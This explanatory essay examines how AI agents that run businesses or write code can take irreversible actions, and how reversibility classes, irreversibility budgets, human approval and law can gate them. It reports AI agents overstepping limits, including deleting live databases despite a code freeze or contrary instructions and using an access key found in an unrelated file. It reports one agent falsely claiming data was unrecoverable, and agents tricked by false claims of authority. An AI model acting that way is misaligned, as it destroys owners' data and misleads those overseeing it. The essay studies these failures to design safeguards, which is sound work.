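An agent that waits for its owner's decision has to know who the owner is. Project Vend, which Andon Labs ran with the AI company Anthropic, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, and staff talked it into selling metal cubes below cost. Stan reports that a newer model and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and imposters.

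The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom in December 2025. Reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot, and the business lost hundreds of dollars. The agent accepted false claims about who had authority over the business and what they had decided, and so did a second agent that was supposed to supervise it as chief executive.

The newsroom was trying to break the machine, so the trial can't show how often an ordinary customer would attempt this. But it does show that a rule such as "close only if the owner says so" can fail even when the agent is trying to follow it. An agent that believes a false order to stop charging might also believe a false order to sell the fittings. The owner's approval has to come through a channel only the owner can use, such as their login, and the agent shouldn't judge whether a message is genuine.

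### Coding agents that deleted live data

The most destructive actions so far have come from agents that were not running a business. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a network for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, whose service writes and hosts software. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

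Asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. This is poor evidence of what led to the command, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the same record that the user can read. But the explanation is consistent with an agent that mistook an empty result for a fault and tried to fix it.

The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried the rollback and it worked. The agent's false claim could have done as much harm as the deletion, because an owner who believed it might have abandoned a project whose data was still recoverable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, called this unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones.

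In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, work on a fault in a live system. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the agent had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment, and that a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon replied that the interruption affected one tool that customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China. It blamed user error, saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon afterwards required a second person to review access to live systems.

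Deleting and rebuilding is often a sensible way to repair a test system, because nobody is waiting to use it. Doing the same to a live system is harmful, because rebuilding the environment doesn't undo the outage. The two accounts disagree about whether to blame the agent or the engineer. It matters more to an owner that nobody else had to approve the deletion beforehand, which is compatible with both accounts.

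The clearest case of 2026 involved PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. In April its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a test environment. The agent encountered a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access key in an unrelated file and sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Within about nine seconds, the command had deleted the live database and its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. Crane's most recent remaining copy was three months old.

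According to the agent's later account, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. Crane's instructions forbade destructive commands that nobody had requested. But Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the key, which Crane's company had created to manage web addresses, also allowed the agent to delete everything. Railway recovered the data some days later and changed the command to delay deletions.

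On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the PocketOS deletion was harder to undo than the Replit one, although the data was restored in both cases. Lemkin could reverse the Replit deletion alone, while Crane needed another company's help and could not know in advance whether it would succeed. An agent that had checked who held the backups, and where, would have known before acting whether its user could reverse the deletion without help.

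In two of the three cases, the requirement to ask first was only a written instruction, which the agent could fail to follow. At Amazon, the software would have asked, but the engineer's permissions made that safeguard ineffective. All three agents were trying to repair a fault, not end anything, so an agent told to seek sign-off before "closing the business" would have seen no reason to ask. A sign-off requirement works better when the owner attaches it to particular operations, such as deleting a volume, rather than to the agent's purpose.

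### What incident reports leave out

Registers of AI incidents collect cases like these but describe them unevenly. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), a software-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, covers the shop worker's dismissal. Its full title states that the dismissal led to financial losses, but the shop had never made a profit, so the losses began well before the dismissal. The entry counts the case as an incident because of the money and lists only economic harm, though it includes workers among those affected. Someone who counted dismissals by searching the register for harm to workers could miss this one.

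A larger problem is that incident reports omit how many agents had access to live data, so we can't calculate a rate. Three deletions would be alarming among 1,000 such agents but reassuring among ten million. Andon Labs at least publishes a count of some of its businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines, and the shop and the café bring the total to nine. Even if none of the nine had ever closed by mistake, we could be 95 percent confident only that the rate of mistaken closures is below about 28 percent.

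Most mistaken closures also go unreported because they rarely leave evidence, while the owner of a deleted database notices within minutes and may be angry enough to write about it. Suppose half of all serious deletions become public, but only one in 100 mistaken closures does. Ten reports of serious deletions and one of a mistaken closure would then represent 20 serious deletions and 100 mistaken closures.

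Small stops of this kind already happen at Andon Market. Stan recounts that in June two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something there while Luna was offline. The clerk on duty had no authority to take payment in any form, so the shop could sell nothing until Luna was back, even though its door was open and nobody had decided to close it. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna to get two mugs, which arrived broken. They published their experience, but a customer who simply left would have left no record except a quiet hour in the sales figures, which an agent might later use to argue for closing the shop.

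A company that runs many agents could collect better evidence than any register by logging every irreversible action its agents propose, whether anyone approved it, and how many agents were running at the time. For closures, it would also need to follow the businesses that owners kept open against an agent's advice. Because owners will mostly overrule the agent where prospects look best, it would need to follow a few businesses kept open at random as well.

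## Testing reversibility checks and human approval

The PocketOS deletion might not have happened if software had detected that the command was irreversible, or if a person had refused it. Researchers have tested both kinds of safeguard, and neither is reliable yet.

### Learning what cannot be undone

The earliest methods come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a penalty for closing off possibilities. It compares the states the agent can still reach after an action with those it could have reached by doing nothing:

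penalty = average over all states s of max{ 0, R(s | did nothing) − R(s | acted) }

R is 1 for a state the agent can reach at once, between 0 and 1 for one that takes longer, and 0 for one it can't reach. If a bakery had four possible future states and selling the ovens ruled out one the agent could have reached at once, the penalty would be one quarter.

Most real environments have too many states to list. Attainable utility preservation, a method by Alexander Turner and colleagues, instead gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them. Selling the ovens incurs a penalty because the bakery could no longer fill an order for bread. Taking out a large loan may also incur one, since the method penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

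In 2021 Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues showed that an agent can learn reversibility from the order of events. They trained a model to look at two moments from one run and guess which came first. If the model can guess reliably, the change between them is probably irreversible. A vase is always whole before it is broken, but a door can be open before or after it is closed. The method needs no human labels, but it learns what usually happens, which may differ from what is possible. If owners seldom reopen closed shops, it would treat even an easily reversed closure as permanent.

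An agent can learn that a broken vase can't be mended by breaking many of them in simulation, but nobody will let it close many real shops to learn which effects can be reversed. For agents that act through tools, someone therefore needs to describe in advance what each tool does and how to undo it.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of such descriptions for 536 tools. Each tool gets one of five classes on their scale:

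| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Reading a database record | Act |
| R1, restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | Creating a database table, which the agent can remove again | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act without explicit authorisation |

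The accompanying software requires human approval before any action in R2 or above. It classes unrecognized tools as R4, and gives an action with several effects the class of its worst one. The details of a request can lower the class. For example, an editing tool has no effect if it only previews a change. A saved copy can also lower the class to R1, but only if the system confirms before the action that the copy exists. No copy can lower the class of a disclosure, because people will still know what they have read.

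Many tools already come with labels from their makers. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, a maker can mark a tool as read-only, destructive or reaching outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes for 481 tools and found that 118 of the results, about a quarter, differed from the registry's classes. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether an agent would need approval. Under the makers' labels, an agent could have freely used 20 tools that required approval under the registry, and would have needed approval for 41 that the registry allowed without it. Makers had marked as read-only ten tools that the registry put in R4.

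None of the 13 comparable R2 tools could match, because the makers have no label for actions that can be compensated. An owner can't tell from the label "destructive" whether recovery takes a $20 fee or a lawsuit.

It is unclear which set of labels is more accurate. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools with AI assistance and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were more severe. The disagreement was greatest for R1, the highest class in which the agent may act without asking. Of the 31 tools the registry had put in R1, Sufi moved 30 to classes that require approval. But the review wasn't independent either, since an AI had proposed 139 of the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches.

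Some of these disagreements are about what counts as an effect. One person may classify a change only by whether the agent can reverse it, while another also considers whether an outsider might have noticed it. An owner has to settle such questions before software can apply the classes consistently.

### Classifying the steps of a wind-down

The classes fit the steps of closing a shop roughly as follows:

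| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze spending before any bill is due | R1 | The old budget is on file and no outsider has noticed |
| Pause an online shop | R2 | Customers see the change, but reopening has a known price |
| Cancel a stock order | R2, later R3 | The shop can retract the cancellation until the supplier relies on it |
| Dismiss a worker | R3 | The worker has to agree to come back |
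| Sell the fittings | R3 | The buyer has to agree to sell them back |
| Dissolve the company | R3 | The board and stockholders have to revoke the dissolution |
| Delete records that have a tested backup | R1 | The agent can restore them alone |
| Delete records that have no copy | R4 | Nobody can restore them |

Under the default rule, an agent could freeze spending and delete backed-up records on its own, but would need approval for any other action. That seems sensible for most shops, though an owner might want to pre-approve a pause, which costs little and may stop losses quickly.

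The rule on disclosures complicates this table. Waghmare and Sufi put any message intended for an outsider in R4, while a change that merely triggers a notification keeps its own class. Cancelling a stock order through the supplier's website would therefore be R2, but cancelling it by email would be R4, as would dismissing a worker by letter or telling a customer that the shop opens at nine. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance. They treat reversibility as separate from severity, so an owner also has to consider how much harm a message could do, not only whether the agent can take it back.

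A gate that checks tool calls also can't catch an omission. If the agent freezes spending on Monday and rent is due on Friday, it makes no call on Friday that would trigger an approval request, and the landlord may end the lease. The owner needs a calendar of deadlines that alerts someone before inaction becomes hard to reverse.

### Undo procedures that failed

An action's reversibility class is reliable only if its undo procedure works. Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo procedures on small, invented files and databases. Some failed even though they appeared to have restored the earlier state.

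In one test, an agent edited a file and a person then edited a different paragraph. The system undid the agent's edit by restoring a saved copy of the whole file, which erased the person's work in all four versions of the test. A more careful procedure compared the original, the agent's version and the current version, then removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

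A similar problem arose with databases. An agent created a table, and someone later added a row to it. Removing the table restored the database to its exact state before the agent acted, but also destroyed the new row. A check that only compared the restored database with the original would have passed.

The error with Git, a system that records successive versions of software, was of a different kind. The registry had classed saving a version as R1 because a documented command undoes it. That command worked in ordinary cases, but if the agent had saved the version while combining two lines of work, the command restored the files and lost the record that the combination was still in progress. If a colleague had saved another version in the meantime, the command removed the colleague's version from the latest history and left the agent's in place.

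Even whether closing a browser tab could be undone depended on the browser and the type of editor. Reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost drafts in a more elaborate editor.

These cases were deliberately chosen, so we can't use them to estimate how often undo procedures fail. They show that a test should check both that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there. Suppose an agent closes a shop's accounts on Monday by mistake and restores Monday's backup on Thursday. The shop gets its old records back but loses every order, refund and payment from the three days in between. An agent should therefore try a recovery on a copy before relying on it, and should treat a backup as less useful with each day of trading after it.

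### A cap on accumulated steps

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 500 calls while winding down a company would take about four irreversible steps. But Claude judged each call in isolation, so the analysis could not detect a series of harmless-looking calls that together shut something down.

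A shop can end through a series of small steps. Suppose an agent trying to save money closes the shop's accounts with five little-used suppliers, sells a display case, cancels the cleaning contract and lets a part-time worker's contract lapse. None of these eight steps would seem to need the owner's approval, but together they may leave the shop unable to trade normally.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an irreversibility budget for such cases. Each action *a* gets a score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1, and the scores add up:

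I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When the total score of its steps reaches a limit, the agent pauses until a person authorises it to continue. If each step, such as closing a supplier's account, selling the display case or cancelling the cleaning, scores 0.1 and the limit is 0.6, the agent has to stop after the sixth step, before it reaches the worker's contract.

Sahoo designed the budget for military agents and illustrated it with an invented mission, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. In the scenario, eight drones each have a budget of 5 but share a limit of 25, below the 40 they could use separately. A chain of shops would need a shared limit too. Otherwise eight agents might each cut a little from their own shop, and the combined cuts could make the chain lose a supplier that needs a minimum volume of orders.

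The rule needs at least two changes before an owner could rely on it. As written, the agent pauses only after the total reaches the limit, so a single action with a score of 1 could do its damage first. One change is that the software should add the next action's score to the total before allowing that action. Sahoo partly addresses this problem by also requiring agents to present their planned actions with the expected total.

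The other problem is that adding the scores of separate actions can understate their combined effect. Deleting either a live database or its backup is fairly safe while the other exists. If each deletion scores 0.1, doing both uses only 0.2 of the budget but destroys the data permanently. The software therefore has to recalculate an action's score after every step. Relative reachability handles this case because it measures what the agent can still restore from its current state. Waghmare and Sufi's classes can handle it if the system checks, immediately before each deletion, that another copy exists.

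An owner may find it easier to set the budget in dollars. For example, the owner could let the agent act without asking as long as its steps cause no more than $500 a month in total unrecoverable losses. The agent could then cancel a small contract, but could not dismantle the shop one small contract at a time.

### How often reviewers catch a mistake

A reversibility check usually ends with a request to a person, so its value depends on how that person responds. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93 percent.

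A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 97 percent of the commands are safe, an attentive reviewer would approve 97 percent of them. Testing whether reviewers notice the dangerous ones requires showing them commands already known to be dangerous.

Anthropic ran this test on 1,053 paid professional testers working with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

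An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the share caught only to 89.6 percent.

The testers may have been less careful than an owner would be. They were working on someone else's code, had nothing to lose and knew they were in a study, though not what it measured. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product that replaces manual approval. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, while a mistaken plan to close a shop may look reasonable, so an owner could find it harder to catch. It would be valuable for independent researchers to repeat the study with people working on their own projects.

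Records of real use also favor the automated check over manual approval, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

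If an owner's attention is no better than the testers', approval provides little reassurance. Suppose 10 percent of an agent's proposals are mistakes, and the owner approves 97 percent of the sound ones and 86.4 percent of the mistaken ones. An approved proposal still has a 9 percent chance of being a mistake. In the earlier example of selling a shop's assets, asking for approval was worth the delay only if the reviewer caught at least 11 percent of mistakes. The testers caught slightly more than that on average, but far less after 50 requests.

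### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Both the fall from 17 to 5 percent and users' settings are consistent with it. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

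Some of this is a reasonable change of method, in which experienced users partly replace approving actions in advance with watching the agent and stepping in. In Anthropic's earlier data, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users.

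Someone monitoring an agent can't stop a deletion that takes nine seconds or take back a dismissal that the worker has already read, so such steps still need prior approval.

Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce the number of requests for approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied their gate to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, such as handling bookings and retail orders. It would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under a rule that distinguished only reading from writing. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, 119 would have finished without a request.

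Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, suggest also sorting actions by their potential damage. Some actions are always forbidden, low-risk ones go ahead automatically, and a person reviews the rest. A shop owner could forbid deleting tax records that the law requires the shop to keep, allow spending freezes and short pauses, and review asset sales and dismissals. An email about opening hours would go out without a request for approval, even though nobody can unsend it. The paper reports no measurements of this design, which depends on sorting the actions correctly.

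### Fewer and better-informed requests

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it presents and 3 percent of its requests to run a command. In another analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Approving a closure plan would be a decision about what to do, the kind people already tend to make.

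However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind, not because they caught a mistake. Researchers could run a better test by planting one serious error in a shop's closure plan, such as selling leased equipment, and asking business owners to review it. They could vary how many requests each owner had already answered and how much information came with the plan, to separate the benefit of asking less often from the benefit of explaining more.

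Reducing the number of approval requests would probably not be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Each request should also give the owner something to check. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that a recovery record identify what the action affects, what information has been saved, who has authority to restore it, how, and under what conditions. The same record would make a useful approval request. An owner could easily approve "Sell the ovens?" without thinking, but would be less likely to do so if the request listed the $6,000 the sale would bring, the $15,000 cost of replacing the ovens, and the $900 cost of a three-month pause.

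However, an agent may read too much into one broad approval for a whole plan. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a software project). The agent also tried to delete copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic's automated check makes the same kind of error. In a test on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, the check let 17 percent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

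An owner who says "wind things down for the winter" hasn't agreed to sell the ovens. The agent can get specific permission without sending many requests by listing every step in R3 or R4 in one request and having the owner approve or strike out each. Separate software could then check each later action against the list. It should also treat the approval as expired if circumstances change, for instance if a large order arrives before the ovens are sold.

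An automated check can enforce such a list more consistently than a tired person, but it can't supply the owner's reasons. It may detect that a command would destroy the customer database but have no record that the owner has agreed to sell that database to a competitor next week. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment tested people on a stream of routine requests, so it doesn't show how well an owner would judge one important request with the relevant accounts attached.

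### What developers tell their models

Developers also try to influence what an agent does before any outside check applies. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. It lists reversibility among the factors that determine how much weight a possible harm deserves. It also says that Claude shouldn't take actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm in the world", even if asked.

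Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect the reasonable business decisions of the people it works for, and to voice its concerns without overriding those decisions. Under these principles, if an owner lawfully decided to close a business, Claude would normally explain any doubts and then carry out the decision. It would have much more reason to refuse if the closure would, say, destroy patients' only medical records.

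Askell and Carlsmith also compare Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand instead of stopping partway through. An agent that develops doubts during a wind-down and stops after dismissing the staff but before ending the lease may leave the owner with rent to pay and nobody to run the shop. It should raise its concerns before the first step and, where possible, take the reversible steps first so that it can still stop with little harm later in the process. Askell and Carlsmith also count unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks as a fault, which fits the evidence on approval fatigue.

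OpenAI's guidance puts more emphasis on side effects. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, lists controlling side effects as one way to limit the damage from errors, along with staying within bounds, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* mainly concern other subjects, such as how models should treat teenagers and handle false premises.

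The difference in wording could matter for a closure. If an owner asks an agent to close a shop, the closure is the intended result, and losing the customer list along the way is a side effect. A principle about side effects would require the agent to protect the list, while one about irreversible harm would also give it a reason to ask whether the owner really wants to close.

Both companies leave much to the model's judgment. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but argue that clear rules make sense when errors are serious enough to make predictability essential. That reasoning supports a fixed list of operations that need human approval.

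## Endings that rules reserve to people

Rules in medicine, company law, employment law and financial regulation show who may stop what, and sometimes why. Most of them predate AI agents that could run a business. They are weaker evidence that dividing authority this way works, because lawmakers often act after a scandal and seldom test a rule against an alternative.

### Boundaries fixed before a trial

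A clinical trial can run for years before anyone knows whether the treatment works. In many large trials, a data monitoring board of independent doctors and statisticians examines the results at planned points, while the people running the trial don't see them.

Repeated looks make false alarms more likely. If a treatment does nothing, one test at the usual 5 percent level wrongly finds an effect 5 percent of the time, but at least one of five evenly spaced tests does so about 14 percent of the time. Wald's sequential test limits such errors when someone checks after every observation. For a few planned looks, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a simpler boundary in 1979. At look k out of K, the result justifies stopping only if Z, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, exceeds

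Z(k) = C·√(K/k)

For five looks and a total error of 5 percent, C is 2.04. The table applies this to an invented trial with 1,000 patients in two equal groups, in which 20 percent of the untreated patients die. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment has no effect.

| Look | Patients so far | Z must exceed | p-value | Deaths without treatment | Most deaths with treatment that justify stopping |
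|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 40 | 17 |
| 3 | 600 | 2.63 | 0.0084 | 60 | 36 |
| 4 | 800 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 80 | 55 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 100 | 75 |

At the first look, even 20 deaths in one group against one in the other would not be enough to stop the trial. The early looks make the final test only slightly stricter than the 1.96 threshold for a trial with a single look.

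Stopping a trial because the treatment works is like an owner ending a pilot to open ten more shops. Closing a failing shop is more like stopping a trial for futility, when success has become too unlikely. Suppose 60 untreated and 58 treated patients have died by the third look at the data. Even if the treatment cuts the death rate from 20 to 14 percent, the trial now has about an 8 percent chance of showing it. A board might recommend stopping, but statisticians often make futility boundaries optional, since continuing past one doesn't raise the risk of approving a useless treatment.

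### Why the board only recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2006 guidance on monitoring boards treats them as advisers. The sponsor, usually a drug company or a public funder, decides whether to stop the trial. It is legally responsible for the trial and may know about other studies or manufacturing problems. But a sponsor who saw interim results could be tempted to change the trial to suit them, so the board normally keeps those results confidential until it has something to recommend.

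Boards also weigh side effects and outside evidence, so crossing a boundary doesn't automatically end a trial. Sometimes a board can't agree, as in 2004, when the US National Institutes of Health stopped a large trial of oestrogen in postmenopausal women after the monitoring board had split over whether to stop it.

An owner could copy this separation by having someone other than the agent running the shop compare the shop's sales with the closing threshold. The owner would still decide whether to close, but neither the agent's nor the owner's attachment to the plan would affect when that question came up.

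Setting a stopping rule in advance doesn't ensure that the results are accurate when a trial stops. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not stopped early. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials showed that a treatment cut deaths by 20 percent, the stopped ones would typically show a cut of about 43 percent. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 deaths or other outcome events, and it persisted even in trials with a formal stopping rule.

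Part of this gap would appear even if nobody had done anything wrong. Trials stop early when their results are unusually good, so the trials that reach the end are partly those that had no lucky streak. The true effect probably lies between the two groups' results, so 0.71 overstates how far the stopped trials were from it.

The same selection affects a proposal to close a shop. Suppose a shop averages ten orders a month, arriving at random, and the agent proposes closure the first time a month brings four or fewer. The agent would propose closing about two thirds of such shops within three years, even though their markets had not changed. Because the proposal always follows an unusually low month, an owner who reads one should look at the whole record, or wait another month if waiting would do little harm, before concluding that sales have more than halved.

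### Votes to end a company

Section 275 of the Delaware Code, which covers dissolving a company, also separates advice from decision, because the board proposes dissolution and the stockholders vote on it. If every stockholder with a vote consents in writing, the directors do not have to act. A sole owner can therefore authorise dissolution in an afternoon, while a company with many stockholders has to call a meeting.

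Section 271 requires a stockholder vote to sell "all or substantially all" of a company's assets, at a meeting called with at least 20 days' notice. A shop that costs $1,000 a week to keep open would spend about $2,900 over those 20 days. The board may drop the sale even after stockholders approve it, but a buyer who already has a contract keeps any rights under it.

These sections protect the stockholders' right to decide on the formal ending or a complete sale. They don't require a vote to dismiss the staff, delete the customer list or sell one oven, so owners who want a say in those steps have to reserve that right separately.

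Revoking a dissolution under section 311 also requires approval from both the board and the stockholders, and the Delaware Code gives the vote to those who held stock on the day the dissolution took effect. An agent that regretted a closure could argue for reversing it but could not do so on its own authority.

Owners also can't simply take the remaining cash. A dissolved Delaware company must first pay or provide for its debts, and if it skips the formal notice procedure for creditors, it must provide for claims likely to emerge within ten years. Stockholders who receive money too soon may have to return some of it. An agent that transferred the company's whole balance to the owner on the last day of trading would be making a serious mistake, even with the owner's approval.

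If two stockholders each own half of a joint venture and can't agree whether to end it, the necessary approval may never come. Section 273 normally lets either stockholder ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to resolve the matter, but the agent running the venture has no such right. It can only warn both owners early and keep losses small while they argue.

### Liability for carrying on

Delaware's sections stop managers from ending a company without its owners' approval. British law penalises directors who let a doomed company keep trading. Section 214 of the *Insolvency Act 1986*, on wrongful trading, applies when a company has gone into insolvent liquidation or administration and a director knew, or should have concluded, beforehand that there was "no reasonable prospect" of avoiding it. A court may then order the director to contribute to the company's assets.

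Losing money does not by itself meet this test. A company can keep trading if it has a realistic rescue plan or expects a large customer to pay. But once the prospect has gone, a director escapes liability only if they took every step they should have to minimise the creditors' potential loss. Closing at once may increase that loss. If a bakery can finish a wedding order for £300 and collect £2,000, completing the order leaves £1,700 more for its creditors.

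The Act holds directors to what a reasonably diligent person in their position would have known, and to a higher standard if they have greater knowledge or skill. This includes functions the company entrusted to them, even if they never performed them. A director who let an agent handle the accounts and ignored its warnings would therefore find it hard to plead ignorance. *The impact of a company's insolvency on directors* (2023), a note from the barristers' chambers No5, explains that "director" covers anyone who occupies the position, with or without the title. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court can't order it to pay, and the liability stays with people or companies.

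Suppose an agent runs a small British company with £40,000 in assets and £60,000 in debts, and correctly concludes that the company can't be saved. Closing today would pay creditors about 67 pence in the pound, but the directors take three weeks to reply. If the company keeps trading as usual and loses £2,000 a week during that time, creditors receive 57 pence. If the agent cuts the loss to £500 a week by no longer buying stock or taking deposits, they receive 64 pence.

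An agent that must wait for a signature should therefore send the directors the forecast and the date on which the money runs out, and take any reversible steps it already has authority to take, rather than carry on as before. The directors should grant that authority in advance, because their delay costs the company more if the agent can do nothing without approval.

American directors face less pressure of this kind. In *Trenwick* (2006), Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to recognise a claim merely for deepening a company's insolvency, and left directors room to pursue a risky rescue in good faith. A director who winds a company down late could therefore owe money in Britain but not in Delaware. The two systems agree more on who may end a company than on how long those people may wait.

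### Dismissals and blocked accounts

For years, delivery and ride-hailing platforms have used software to end people's work. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber over how it had blocked drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

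The legal basis was Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It permits some exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. A company can't always avoid the article by having a person make the final decision. In a 2023 case about the credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation to dismiss someone might count as the decision if the employer always follows it.

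The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is stricter. Under Article 10, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account "shall be taken by a human being". The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation.

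To make human oversight effective, the directive also requires staff who oversee the software to have the competence, training and authority to override it, and it bars the platform from punishing them for doing so. But Article 10 sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't specify what the person has to read. Someone who approves 200 deactivations an hour might technically comply, despite the approval fatigue that pace would bring.

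Mistaken deactivations of gig workers seem to be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The figures are self-reported, and deactivated workers may have been more likely to respond. If the figures are even roughly right, many of these deactivations were mistakes, and restoring an account doesn't by itself replace the lost income.

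Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 did so in time (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the directive (Haász, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). Germany had published no draft by late September, when the chamber that represents its states asked the government for a bill (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026).

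The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until it is part of national law. In the other 23 countries, a deactivated driver must still rely on the GDPR and existing national law. Even full adoption would leave out most shops, because the directive covers platforms that organise work at customers' request. It wouldn't apply to a barista employed by Mona's café in Stockholm, although the GDPR would.

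### Oversight without a reserved decision

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to ordinary employers. It classes AI systems intended for decisions on promotion or dismissal as high-risk. Under Article 14, the makers of these systems must design them so that people can understand the output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system. The Act also mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Under Article 26, employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must tell workers that they will be subject to the system.

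However, the Act requires only that a person be able to intervene in dismissal decisions, not that a person make each one. It is stricter about identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An employer could voluntarily adopt that check for dismissals.

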